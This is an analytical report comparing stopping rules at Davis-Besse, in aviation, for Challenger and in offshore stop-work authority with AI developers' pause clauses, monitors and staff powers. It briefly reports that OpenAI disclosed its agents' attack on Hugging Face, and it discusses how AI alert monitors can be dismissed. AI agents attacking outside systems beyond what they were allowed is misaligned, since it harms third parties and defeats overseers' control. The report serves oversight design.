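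The NRC kept no record of who attended the meeting or how they voted. It also accepted FirstEnergy's promise of a dedicated control room operator before the two sides had agreed what that meant. In a briefing two days after the meeting, staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles in the NRC's guidance. They sent FirstEnergy a written justification a year later and called the delay an oversight.

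Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, within the range that NRC staff had predicted. On 7 March, during repairs, workers found a hole that nobody had predicted, the size of a pineapple, in the vessel head. Boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

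According to GAO, the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The NRC estimated in 2004 that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months before the head failed, but warned that the estimate was very uncertain. FirstEnergy's original shutdown date was six weeks after the actual one. At the low end of the estimate, the head would have failed only about two and a half weeks after that original date.

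Nobody had ordered the inspection to look for corrosion. Stopping can reveal faults that nobody was looking for, and risk estimates tend to leave out this advantage because they can include only faults that people have already imagined. Similarly, during OpenAI's September 2026 pause, teams testing its restricted systems found further weaknesses.

### How much did cost matter?

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay "in large part" to reduce FirstEnergy's costs. Staff told him they had considered cost when they first chose the December date, and understood that FirstEnergy wanted a later one to save money. One manager wrote that it would be "punitive" to shut a plant down for a month to wait for inspection equipment. The NRC had a formal goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on operators.

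The NRC's commissioners unanimously rejected this conclusion. In their response, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the agency's chairman argued that staff had allowed the delay only after agreeing that it posed no significant safety concern. He added that the bulletin had always let operators justify a later date, and that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about the cracks. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about at the time.

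Meserve is right that the hole in the vessel head does not prove the decision was unreasonable in November 2001. But the decision had faults that were visible at the time, including those involving the missing records and the four safety principles. GAO later found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. That makes it hard to believe that safety had been fully settled before anyone considered the cost.

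The Inspector General also thought that staff had come to demand "absolute proof" of danger before closing a plant. Meserve denied this and said that an order based on a lack of assurance needed no such proof. He described the law correctly, but several staff members had told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without proof. They worried about losing in court, although FirstEnergy's president had already told the director that a phone call would be enough to make him shut the plant down.

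GAO attributed part of the problem to the NRC's lack of guidance on when to order a shutdown. Staff instead used the guidance for licence amendments, which did not explain how to weigh safety factors against each other. GAO recommended writing specific guidance for shutdowns, but the NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

The delay spared FirstEnergy an extra shutdown. By the time the NRC let the plant restart in March 2004, the long stop and the repairs had cost the company about $640 million. Most of that cost was probably unavoidable by late 2001 because the corrosion was already years old, so it resulted more from missing the damage than from waiting six weeks.

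### What AI developers could copy

Staff can use nuclear shutdown rules because they can read a number, start a clock and know what happens when the time runs out. The licence gives the operator a strong reason to comply, and the NRC has inspectors at every operating plant. AI policies have only some of these features.

| Feature | US nuclear plants | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Pressures, temperatures and counts of working equipment | Few; most thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" |
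| Clocks | Hours to repair a fault and to reach each shutdown state | OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, but no deadline for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| Faults the rules do not cover | Shutdown | Work may continue, although OpenAI now describes reviews before each new stage |
| Penalty | Fines, or suspension or loss of the licence | No licence; a California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks |
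| Inspectors | NRC staff based at the plant | Outside reviewers who may criticise but cannot order a stop |
| Records | A report on every required shutdown | Mostly what the company chooses to publish |

Numerical limits are the hardest feature to copy, because nobody can yet measure a model's danger as reliably as the pressure in a pipe. Deadlines are easier because they need no new science. A clause could give a developer 14 days to settle a doubt like the one about Astra, and require it to treat the model as over the threshold if it could not. OpenAI took 25 days to settle the doubt about Astra. The 14-day limit would be as arbitrary as 31 December, so the company would have to accept it in advance.

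A deadline that starts when doubt arises would also deal with the problem that made the 30-hour rule fail at Davis-Besse, because it would give a company a reason to run the tests quickly.

Inspectors would help less if they did not know what to look for. The NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had information that boric acid was on the vessel head and clogging air monitors, but did not realise what these signs could mean and did not fully report them. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions about its condition.

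## What do aviation and spaceflight show about stopping rules?

Airline pilots have a stopping rule almost as exact as those in a nuclear licence, but they ignore it about 97 per cent of the time it applies. Shortly before landing, an airliner should be on the right path, at the right speed and descending no faster than 1,000 feet a minute, with its wheels down and flaps set. Otherwise the approach is unstable, and most airlines require a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs away and tries again.

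Nuclear operators must report every shutdown their rules require. But when pilots continue an unstable approach, they nearly always land safely, and the airline may never raise the matter.

### Why pilots continue unstable approaches

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), written for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reports that between 3.5 and 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon about 3 per cent of those. At the higher rate, 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would abandon about 120 of them and continue the other 3,880.

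About 65 per cent of accidents happen during approach and landing, and the report estimates that go-arounds could prevent roughly half of all accidents. That estimate is probably too high, because it rests on judgements made after the fact and go-arounds carry their own risks. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits.

The researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why they continue unstable approaches. Pilots who had both continued an unstable approach and gone around from one in the past five years were randomly assigned to describe one or the other. This let the researchers compare the two situations without simply comparing cautious pilots with bold ones.

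The pilots who continued had seen little danger. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the approach was, they gave an average rating of 2.4, against 4.2 for those who went around. They said their own experience had influenced them most, and the aircraft's instability much less. Neither group felt much pressure from the company to land. Many also thought their airline's criteria were unrealistic, and fewer than half had discussed going around.

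Yet the same pilots tended to agree afterwards that they should not have continued. The survey may have prompted some of that regret by asking them to explain why they had broken a rule. The volunteers may also have been unusually careful. More than a quarter said that in the past five years they had gone around from an unstable approach but had not continued one, which is a surprisingly high share when pilots across the industry abandon only 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

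Managers knew little about the problem. Of the 128 in the study, 34 estimated how often crews across the industry followed the rule, and their average answer was 20 per cent. Managers who estimated their own airline's rate put it at 34 per cent on average. Part of the reason may be that many airlines programme their flight-data systems to report an approach only when it breaks more than one criterion, although breaking one is enough to require a go-around.

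### The proposal to move the line

The Foundation's older guidance called for a stable approach by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and by 500 feet in clear weather. Below those heights, an unstable crew had to go around. Blajev and Curtis proposed three checks instead:

- At 1,000 feet, the crew confirms that the wheels and flaps are set for landing.
- At 500 feet, the aircraft should be fully stable, but the crew may continue if it can correct the fault in time.
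- At 300 feet or below, the crew goes around without hesitation if the aircraft is unstable.

At each check one pilot must speak and the other must answer, even when all is well. Under many existing procedures a pilot speaks up only if something is wrong, so silence can mean that the approach is stable or that a junior pilot is reluctant to challenge the captain.

The researchers chose 300 feet by working through a bad case, in which an aircraft is sinking at 1,500 feet a minute, twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. Aircraft rules allow the engines eight seconds to deliver enough power to climb. In that time the aircraft would drop 1,500 ÷ 60 × 8 = 200 feet, leaving 100 feet to spare.

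This resembles some of the changes to AI policies, because the people who wrote the rule relaxed it after others failed to follow it. But there are reasons to see the proposal as an honest correction. The Foundation published its calculation and planned an operational trial before adopting the change, and it had no particular flight that depended on a more lenient rule.

However, the change would improve the compliance figures even if no pilot behaved differently. A crew that is unstable at 500 feet but stable at 300 breaks the old rule in clear weather and complies with the new one. To tell whether the new rule had made flying safer, an airline would also have to count unstable landings and accidents. The same caution applies when an AI developer redefines a threshold and then reports that its models are below it.

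Campbell, Zaal and Schroeder tested proposed criteria in a simulator. The criteria allowed pilots to make corrections at two higher checks, but called for a go-around at 300 feet if the approach still didn't meet them. Most pilots would have accepted the criteria with minor changes, though many were uneasy about waiting until 300 feet. Another paper by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues still recommended the same arrangement.

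### Can airlines raise compliance?

A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis off the record that their crews followed the go-around rule nearly 100 per cent of the time. If that is true, low compliance is not inevitable. But nobody has published the data behind the claim, and the figure depends on what each airline counts as an unstable approach.

One airline tried active oversight from June 2013 to May 2015, according to a presentation hosted by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It set targets for compliance and investigated every unstable approach that a crew continued. Automation may also help. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) gave several airline pilots a digital assistant in a simulator and found that it improved compliance with the go-around rule. An alarm doesn't depend on a crew member's willingness to challenge the captain, although pilots may respond to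 it more reliably in an experiment than on a routine flight.

More recent figures are patchy and do not show that the industry has solved the problem. FOCA's *unstabilised approaches*, a page from the Swiss aviation regulator, reports that crews corrected a third of the 2024 cases "rather late", though none led to an accident or serious incident. Worldwide, airliners had nine fatal approach and landing accidents that year, according to Werfelman (2025).

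Unclear wording also still causes trouble. In February 2025, an Embraer crew continued an unstable approach near Darwin, Australia. *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin*, by the ATSB, Australia's accident investigator, reports that the airline afterwards reminded pilots that one of its limits applied only to visual circuits and circling approaches. Blajev and Curtis had warned about a similar exception in the Foundation's own guidance. If pilots may still be turning towards the runway at 300 feet on one kind of approach, they can easily conclude that 300 feet is safe on all of them.

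### Six waivers before Challenger

NASA's space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments. A primary ring was supposed to hold back hot gas, with a secondary ring behind it.

In June 1985 engineers examined a booster from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. Gas had reached the secondary ring and eroded it too. In July NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights, which meant that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching.

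The constraint did not stop any launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had imposed it and then "regularly waived" it, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). He waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

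According to the commission's hearing record, the first of those flights went ahead because a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch was supposed to confirm that the secondary ring was properly seated. But gas had just damaged a secondary ring. NASA was also relying on the secondary ring as a backup, although since 1982 it had classed the seals as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

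Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, objected to this reasoning in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* (Boisjoly, 1985), a memo to his vice-president on 31 July. He wrote that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to keep flying without fear of failure while engineers studied the problem. He warned that the same thing could happen in a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster, and six months later a field joint failed on Challenger.

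Each safe flight made the next waiver easier to justify, but the flights were weak evidence of safety. Suppose the seals had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle on every launch. Even with that intolerable risk, six launches in a row would all succeed 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance", in which a group gradually accepts results or behaviour that its own standards once ruled out. Engineers had not designed the O-rings to erode at all. When some did and the shuttle returned safely, NASA and Thiokol accepted a little erosion, and then judged worse damage against that new standard.

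In Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, which included waivers, and did not knowingly risk the crew's lives. This makes the case more troubling for anyone designing a pause clause, because a company could document every exception and still drift into danger. Blajev and Curtis also apply Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", to pilots for whom continuing an unstable approach has become normal.

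### How the burden of proof changed overnight

On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted far colder weather than for any previous flight. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that the O-rings had to move to seal the joint as the booster's casing swelled, and that cold rubber moves slowly. In a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

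NASA managers challenged the recommendation. The evidence on temperature was mixed, since one of the warmest launches had also let gas past a ring. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joint, and Mulloy objected that Thiokol was in effect inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight. NASA managers used this gap in the rules as an argument for launching, whereas a nuclear plant shuts down when its rules don't cover a situation.

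A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but Boisjoly told the commission that this time the engineers had to prove it was not. They could not, because nobody had ever flown in such cold. Thiokol's managers left the teleconference to confer among themselves, overruled the engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

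Mulloy disputed parts of this history, telling the commission that one account of that day's events "at best may be misleading". He was right that the data did not prove a link between cold and damage. But if Thiokol had to show that the launch was safe, the lack of data was itself a reason to wait. NRC staff shifted the burden of proof in the same way over Davis-Besse.

An AI developer can reverse the burden of proof without noticing. Its policy may require evidence that a model is safely below a threshold, while the people at the pre-launch meeting end up looking for proof that the model is above it. A written record of which question they answered would make the change visible.

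### The DC-10 cargo door

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can issue a binding order, called an airworthiness directive, that grounds an aircraft type or requires repairs before it flies again. A manufacturer can also issue a service bulletin, which recommends repairs but does not oblige an airline to make them.

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had a cargo door that could look closed when its latches had not engaged. One blew off during tests in 1970. Another came off an American Airlines flight near Windsor, Ontario, on 12 June 1972, at about 11,750 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor*. The sudden loss of pressure made part of the cabin floor collapse. The control cables ran through that floor, but the pilots managed to land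 and nobody died.

An accident of this kind would ordinarily have led to a directive, according to the encyclopaedia article *DC-10 Case*. Instead, the head of the FAA spoke to the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* recounts that the two men decided their organisations worked together well enough to do without one. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* calls the result "a gentleman's agreement" that let the company make its own fix in its own time.

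On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. Three days later the FAA ordered immediate changes to the doors. A later version of the order, FAA's *74-08-04 McDonnell Douglas* (1975), requires airlines to fit inspection ports and check the doors "prior to further flight", following a manufacturer's bulletin dated 19 June 1972. The manufacturer had issued that bulletin a week after the Windsor accident, 20 months before the FAA made the work compulsory.

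A directive in 1972 might not have saved the Turkish aircraft, because factory records wrongly showed that workers had finished modifying its door. A directive would have given inspectors a stronger reason to check, but a false record can hide a failure to comply whether the rule is binding or voluntary.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive, but it only required airlines to add pilot instructions to their flight manuals. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

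That December, FAA staff estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. A House of Representatives committee made the analysis public a year later. That is a shocking number of crashes for a modern airliner, but it didn't settle whether the aircraft could fly for a few more months.

A rough calculation shows why. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying at the time, so they would complete at most about 145 aircraft-years before the date of the second crash. The implied chance of another crash in that period was about 1.5 per cent.

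Anyone who trusted the estimate could therefore see a short delay as tolerable, although 1.5 per cent is a high risk for a few months of flying. But the aircraft's record suggested the estimate was too low. The whole fleet had probably completed fewer than 300 combined years of service before the Lion Air crash, whereas the estimate implied one crash every 9,600 years of service. A single accident could have been bad luck, but it was a reason to distrust the estimate.

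An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the fleet on 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to a similarity with the earlier Lion Air crash. China and the EU had acted on suspicion, while the FAA waited for evidence that the two crashes had a common cause. The FAA didn't let the aircraft return to service for 20 months.

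### The Boeing 787 batteries

Regulators stopped the Boeing 787 much earlier. A battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston on 7 January 2013. The FAA announced a review four days later, while officials insisted that the aircraft was safe. On 16 January a battery on an All Nippon Airways flight gave off smoke, and the crew made an emergency landing. The two Japanese airlines, which owned nearly half of the 50 aircraft in service, voluntarily stopped flying theirs. The FAA grounded US-operated 787s the same day, and other regulators followed.

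Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the expected number of such failures was at most 0.01. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 20,000. Nobody yet knew why the batteries had failed, but Boeing's safety argument was clearly wrong.

| | DC-10 cargo door | 737 MAX | 787 batteries |
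|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Door lost in flight, June 1972, no deaths | First crash, October 2018, 189 deaths | Battery fire on the ground, January 2013, no deaths |
| The FAA's first response | Informal agreement with the manufacturer | Directive on pilot instructions | Safety review |
| What set off the binding stop | A crash with 346 deaths | A second crash, with 157 deaths, and evidence linking the two | A second battery failure |
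| Time from warning to stop | About 21 months | About 19 weeks | 9 days |
| Deaths before the stop | 346 | 346 | 0 |

Grounding the 787 was also the least disruptive of the three decisions. The fleet was small and new, so airlines could use other aircraft for many of its flights. One case cannot show whether the FAA acted quickly because the evidence was so clear or because stopping caused relatively little disruption.

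### Do the patterns hold?

These cases suggest that people tend to waive a stopping rule when it does not take effect automatically and nothing went wrong the last time they ignored it. The launch constraint and the go-around rule both fit this pattern, and the DC-10 fits it in part, since the harmless outcome at Windsor made an informal promise seem adequate.

The 787 is an exception, because no rule forced the FAA to act and nobody had died. Boeing's numerical prediction may have helped, because two failures plainly contradicted it. Yet NASA also had a clear expectation, that hot gas would not erode the rings, and changed it when the evidence contradicted it.

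Having an outside regulator does not fully explain the difference either. Mulloy was waiving a constraint on his own project, while the FAA was judging Boeing's aircraft. But the FAA was just as separate from the manufacturers when it let the DC-10 and the 737 MAX keep flying. Independence probably helps, but the regulator still has to be willing to ground an aircraft before it knows exactly what is wrong.

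People may also ignore a rule that applies too often. The pilots' complaints about unrealistic criteria support this, and a crew that corrects an unstable approach at 600 feet learns that the rule was stricter than necessary. But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. The launch constraint resulted from one badly damaged joint, and NASA waived it every time. If the two airlines' claims are accurate, crews can follow the go-around rule almost every time. Nuclear operators, who could lose their licence, also obey strict rules.

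An AI developer's staff may therefore not respect a threshold just because it is more lenient. Someone also has to notice each exception and ask about it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts has this weakness, because staff who dismiss many false alarms could become quicker to dismiss a real one. The company could publish how many alerts staff dismissed and have someone outside the team recheck a sample of them.

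Waivers also need a limit. A pause clause could let one executive waive it once, for a fixed period, but require board approval for a second consecutive waiver. Under such a rule, Mulloy could have cleared one flight after the July constraint, but the next would have needed approval from people who in fact did not know the constraint existed.

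## How often do people who may stop work do so, and what holds them back?

On an American offshore oil rig, anyone who sees an imminent danger may stop the work without asking a manager. This right is called stop-work authority, and many high-risk industries have something similar. There are few good figures on how often workers use it. In the most detailed field study, crews stopped jobs on more than half of the days a researcher spent with them. They did so mostly because another crew could do the job better, and hardly ever because a written rule required it.

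No leading AI developer appears to have published a policy giving its staff a similar right to stop work. Employees can report concerns and sometimes persuade executives, but executives decide whether to stop.

### What the offshore rule requires

The US government made stop-work authority compulsory for offshore operators in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Operators must give all personnel, including contractors, the authority to stop or refuse a task "without fear of reprisal". The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, according to CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the task must make sure it stops in an orderly way.

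Work can resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides the danger is over or never existed. That person must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable, according to FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* Operators must also teach the procedure to new staff and review it at every safety meeting.

The most junior person on the rig can stop a task but cannot keep it stopped. A false alarm may delay work by only a few minutes, so it is reasonable to trust everyone with this power. But a senior person who misjudges the danger can restart the work just as quickly.

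### Why workers hesitate

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, used focus groups to study what helps and hinders people who want to stop work. Some obstacles varied with a person's attitudes and skill at speaking up. These included fear of how others would react, doubts about credibility, and disagreement about how dangerous a task was. Experience and job security also made a difference. Formal policies helped because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping. Support from managers and colleagues also helped.

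SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports similar obstacles. Workers may hesitate to stop work if they are new to a job or crew, or if colleagues tell them "this is how we've always done it".

Focus groups can help explain why people hesitate to step in, but they don't measure how often people do. One of the few figures comes from a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a consultancy that sold training in how to intervene. About 2,600 employees in several industries said they stepped in on about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. The true share may be lower, since people tend to remember behaving better than they did. Stepping in also includes speaking quietly to a colleague, which is much easier than halting a job.

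### What crews did at a water utility

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is based on watching people at work instead of asking them to recall it. The lead researcher studied a water utility over three months. He rode along with six crews, ten operators in all, as they repaired burst mains and leaking pipes, and later interviewed supervisors and safety representatives.

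Crews often stopped work. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. Two-person crews did so less often, but still more than once a week on average. They usually returned the job to the scheduling office with a note of what the next crew would need.

The researchers counted every job that a crew considered leaving, or left, unfinished at the assigned time, so these figures are not a rate of stopping for safety. Reasons included lacking the right tools, running out of time in the shift, and not wanting to cut off customers' water around dinner time. Many of these decisions also made the work safer, but the crews thought of them as ordinary planning.

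Written rules had much less effect. Before hazardous work, crews had to confirm each precaution on a checklist and were supposed to cancel the job if they could not meet a requirement. All but one crew said at least one item was impossible. They ticked it, crossed it or left it blank, and carried on. One operator estimated that doing all the daily vehicle checks properly could take a two-person crew two hours.

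The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once. An operator found that a repair was inside a railway corridor, where crews need a rail observer, and phoned to ask for one. He had not opened the checklist, but he knew the rule. He knew that stopping would help, because the next crew could do the job with an observer present. Cancelling a job over a checklist item that no crew could meet would only have passed the problem to someone else.

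This explanation is more useful than a lack of courage. Havinga and colleagues note that assertiveness training has made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but that reviews have not found that the broader courses that include it improve safety. They suggest giving crews another way to complete the job, such as a specialist team that can take over.

Conditions at the utility were unusually favourable for stopping work. One operator said that when someone stops because of a safety concern, "people take you seriously", and crews rarely had to justify handing a job back. Crews were less willing to stop when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when an urgent job had no replacement crew. Supervisors arranged which crews the researcher could join, so he may have seen some of the better ones.

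### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, company policy gave everyone on board the authority to stop work. Earlier that day, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of a new well would keep oil and gas out. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches the gauges. If the cement is holding, the pressure stays down.

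The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but it kept rising again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A supervisor blamed a "bladder effect", saying that heavy fluid higher up was pressing on the pipe. Investigators later found that this made no sense. The crew repeated the test on a smaller pipe connected to the same well, saw no flow for 30 minutes, and accepted that result even though the drill pipe gauge still read 1,400. Less than two hours later, gas reached the rig.

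According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, another supervisor had been convinced something was wrong, but his shift ended and the man who relieved him offered the bladder explanation. The commission also cited a survey of the crew from the month before, in which 46 per cent thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. The well was about six weeks behind schedule.

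Fear and delay may have mattered, but the authority to stop work would have been hard to use even without them. The men who accepted the test believed the well was safe, so they saw no reason to stop work. There was no standard procedure for running the test or interpreting its result, and a plausible explanation was enough to end the discussion. A rule that a failed test is treated as failed until someone outside the crew has checked the explanation would have protected them better than a reminder to speak up.

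AI developers are tempted to explain away worrying test results. Staff can nearly always suggest a harmless reason, such as a faulty grader or a badly worded question, and they will often be right.

### Toyota's cord

Assembly workers at Toyota have long used a cord above the line to report problems. Pulling it turns on a light and calls a team leader, while the car keeps moving. If the worker and leader solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the leader cancels the alert; otherwise, that section of the line stops.

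A 1992 Harvard Business School case study by Kazuhiro Mishina found that a worker at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord to call for help nearly a dozen times per shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line. The line stopped by default if nobody could resolve the fault in time, so workers did not have to decide by themselves that a fault justified a stop.

If no one on a Toyota line reports a problem all day, the supervisor has reason to worry, because a line without any problems is unlikely. On an oil rig, a year without a stop could mean either that the work was safe or that people were afraid to speak up.

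The cord is a better model for small faults than for rare disasters. Most pulls concern a loose part or a missing bolt that the worker can point to, and a stop usually lasts only minutes. The plant's record does not show that the same workers would halt production for two weeks on a suspicion. But frequent small stops give people practice and make it harder for managers to treat every stop as a crisis.

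### How much evidence should a stoppage need?

The US Supreme Court set a demanding standard in *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974). Airflow at a Pennsylvania mine had dropped far below normal in 1971, and an investigation found that three foremen had recorded false readings. The company let two of them return to work while they faced criminal charges, and the miners walked out.

Their union had agreed to settle such disputes by arbitration, so the strike broke the union's contract unless a federal law protected it. That law covers workers who stop in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". The Court ruled that the union needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger, not just an honest belief in it.

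The miners had good evidence that the foremen had endangered them before, but that did not prove the mine was dangerous now. An AI safety researcher could easily be in the same position, with strong reasons to distrust a model's test results but no proof that the model is harmful.

The Court was ruling on a strike that closed a mine, and its standard would be far too strict for an hour's pause. Workers who had to collect objective evidence before stopping a task would often have to let the task continue while they collected it. The offshore rule sensibly relies only on what a person could reasonably expect.

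The trial judge in the Gateway case ordered the miners back to work but suspended the two foremen until an arbitrator ruled on the dispute, which removed the disputed danger without closing the mine. An AI developer could similarly cut off a model's internet access or stop using it in research while someone examines an employee's concern.

### Who may stop work at an AI developer

| Developer | Who decides | Who else has a say | What other employees can do |
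|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary in some cases | Report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The Safety Advisory Group advises, and the board may reverse a decision | Raise concerns, and ask for a summary of test results and the group's advice |
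| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | Not specified | No right to stop work in its published framework |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has duties that could conflict. The officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic therefore also lets staff report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member.

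Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. But the policy does not require Anthropic to pause the disputed work during the investigation, so a model can keep training until the investigation ends.

AIWI, which published a summary of Anthropic's reporting policy, points out that the channel also covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to separate, unpublished policies. Because the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, an employee who thought in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release would have had no breach to report. A February 2026 update lets staff ask informally about a possible violation, which should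 help those who are unsure whether a rule applies.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has expertise but little independence. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without the group, since OpenAI specifies that it cannot "filibuster". In its framework, OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable for an ordinary launch, but it discourages the group from recommending a broad halt when the danger is poorly understood.

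OpenAI's board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board may reverse their decisions or order a different course. An employee who wanted to stop a run urgently would still need the concern to reach the board in time. The framework has a fast track for sudden risks, but it only speeds up the group's review.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework put bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council in charge of the response to dangerous capabilities. Committees can bring more knowledge to a decision than one engineer can, but they are a slow way to stop a model that is already misbehaving.

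OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which leaves the decision to on-call staff, comes closest to stop-work authority. But the process starts with an automated alert, and the published rule doesn't cover an engineer who notices something the monitor missed.

Developers may give staff more freedom to stop work than they state in their policies. Employees can also succeed by persuasion, as Anthropic's safety staff did over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But those staff needed Dario Amodei's agreement, whereas an offshore worker can stop a task without asking anyone.

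### What employees asked for in July 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their stated aim was an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNN, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

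*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, explains that the signers wanted the ability to slow down later, not at once as the headlines suggested, and quotes several of them. Dean Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic was more alarmed, and put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent. He wanted time for better research into how models work, and for independent auditors to gain experience overseeing AI companies.

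The signers asked for a brake on the whole industry, which would not let any of them stop a run at their own company. Crews at the water utility saw no point in cancelling a job if the next crew would do it under the same conditions. The signers may have preferred an industry-wide brake for a similar reason, since an AI researcher may expect a rival to continue whatever one company stops. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in similar terms.

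Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi also quotes, rejects this comparison. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that it makes sense to stop even if no one else does, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to do the same. His second point fits the evidence from workplaces, where people stop more readily when they know colleagues have done so without punishment.

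The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether staff would challenge their own employer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, thezvi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it was probably safe at those companies. An earlier group of current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind felt less secure. They asked for protection from retaliation and said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns publicly, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

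### Could an AI developer let anyone stop a run?

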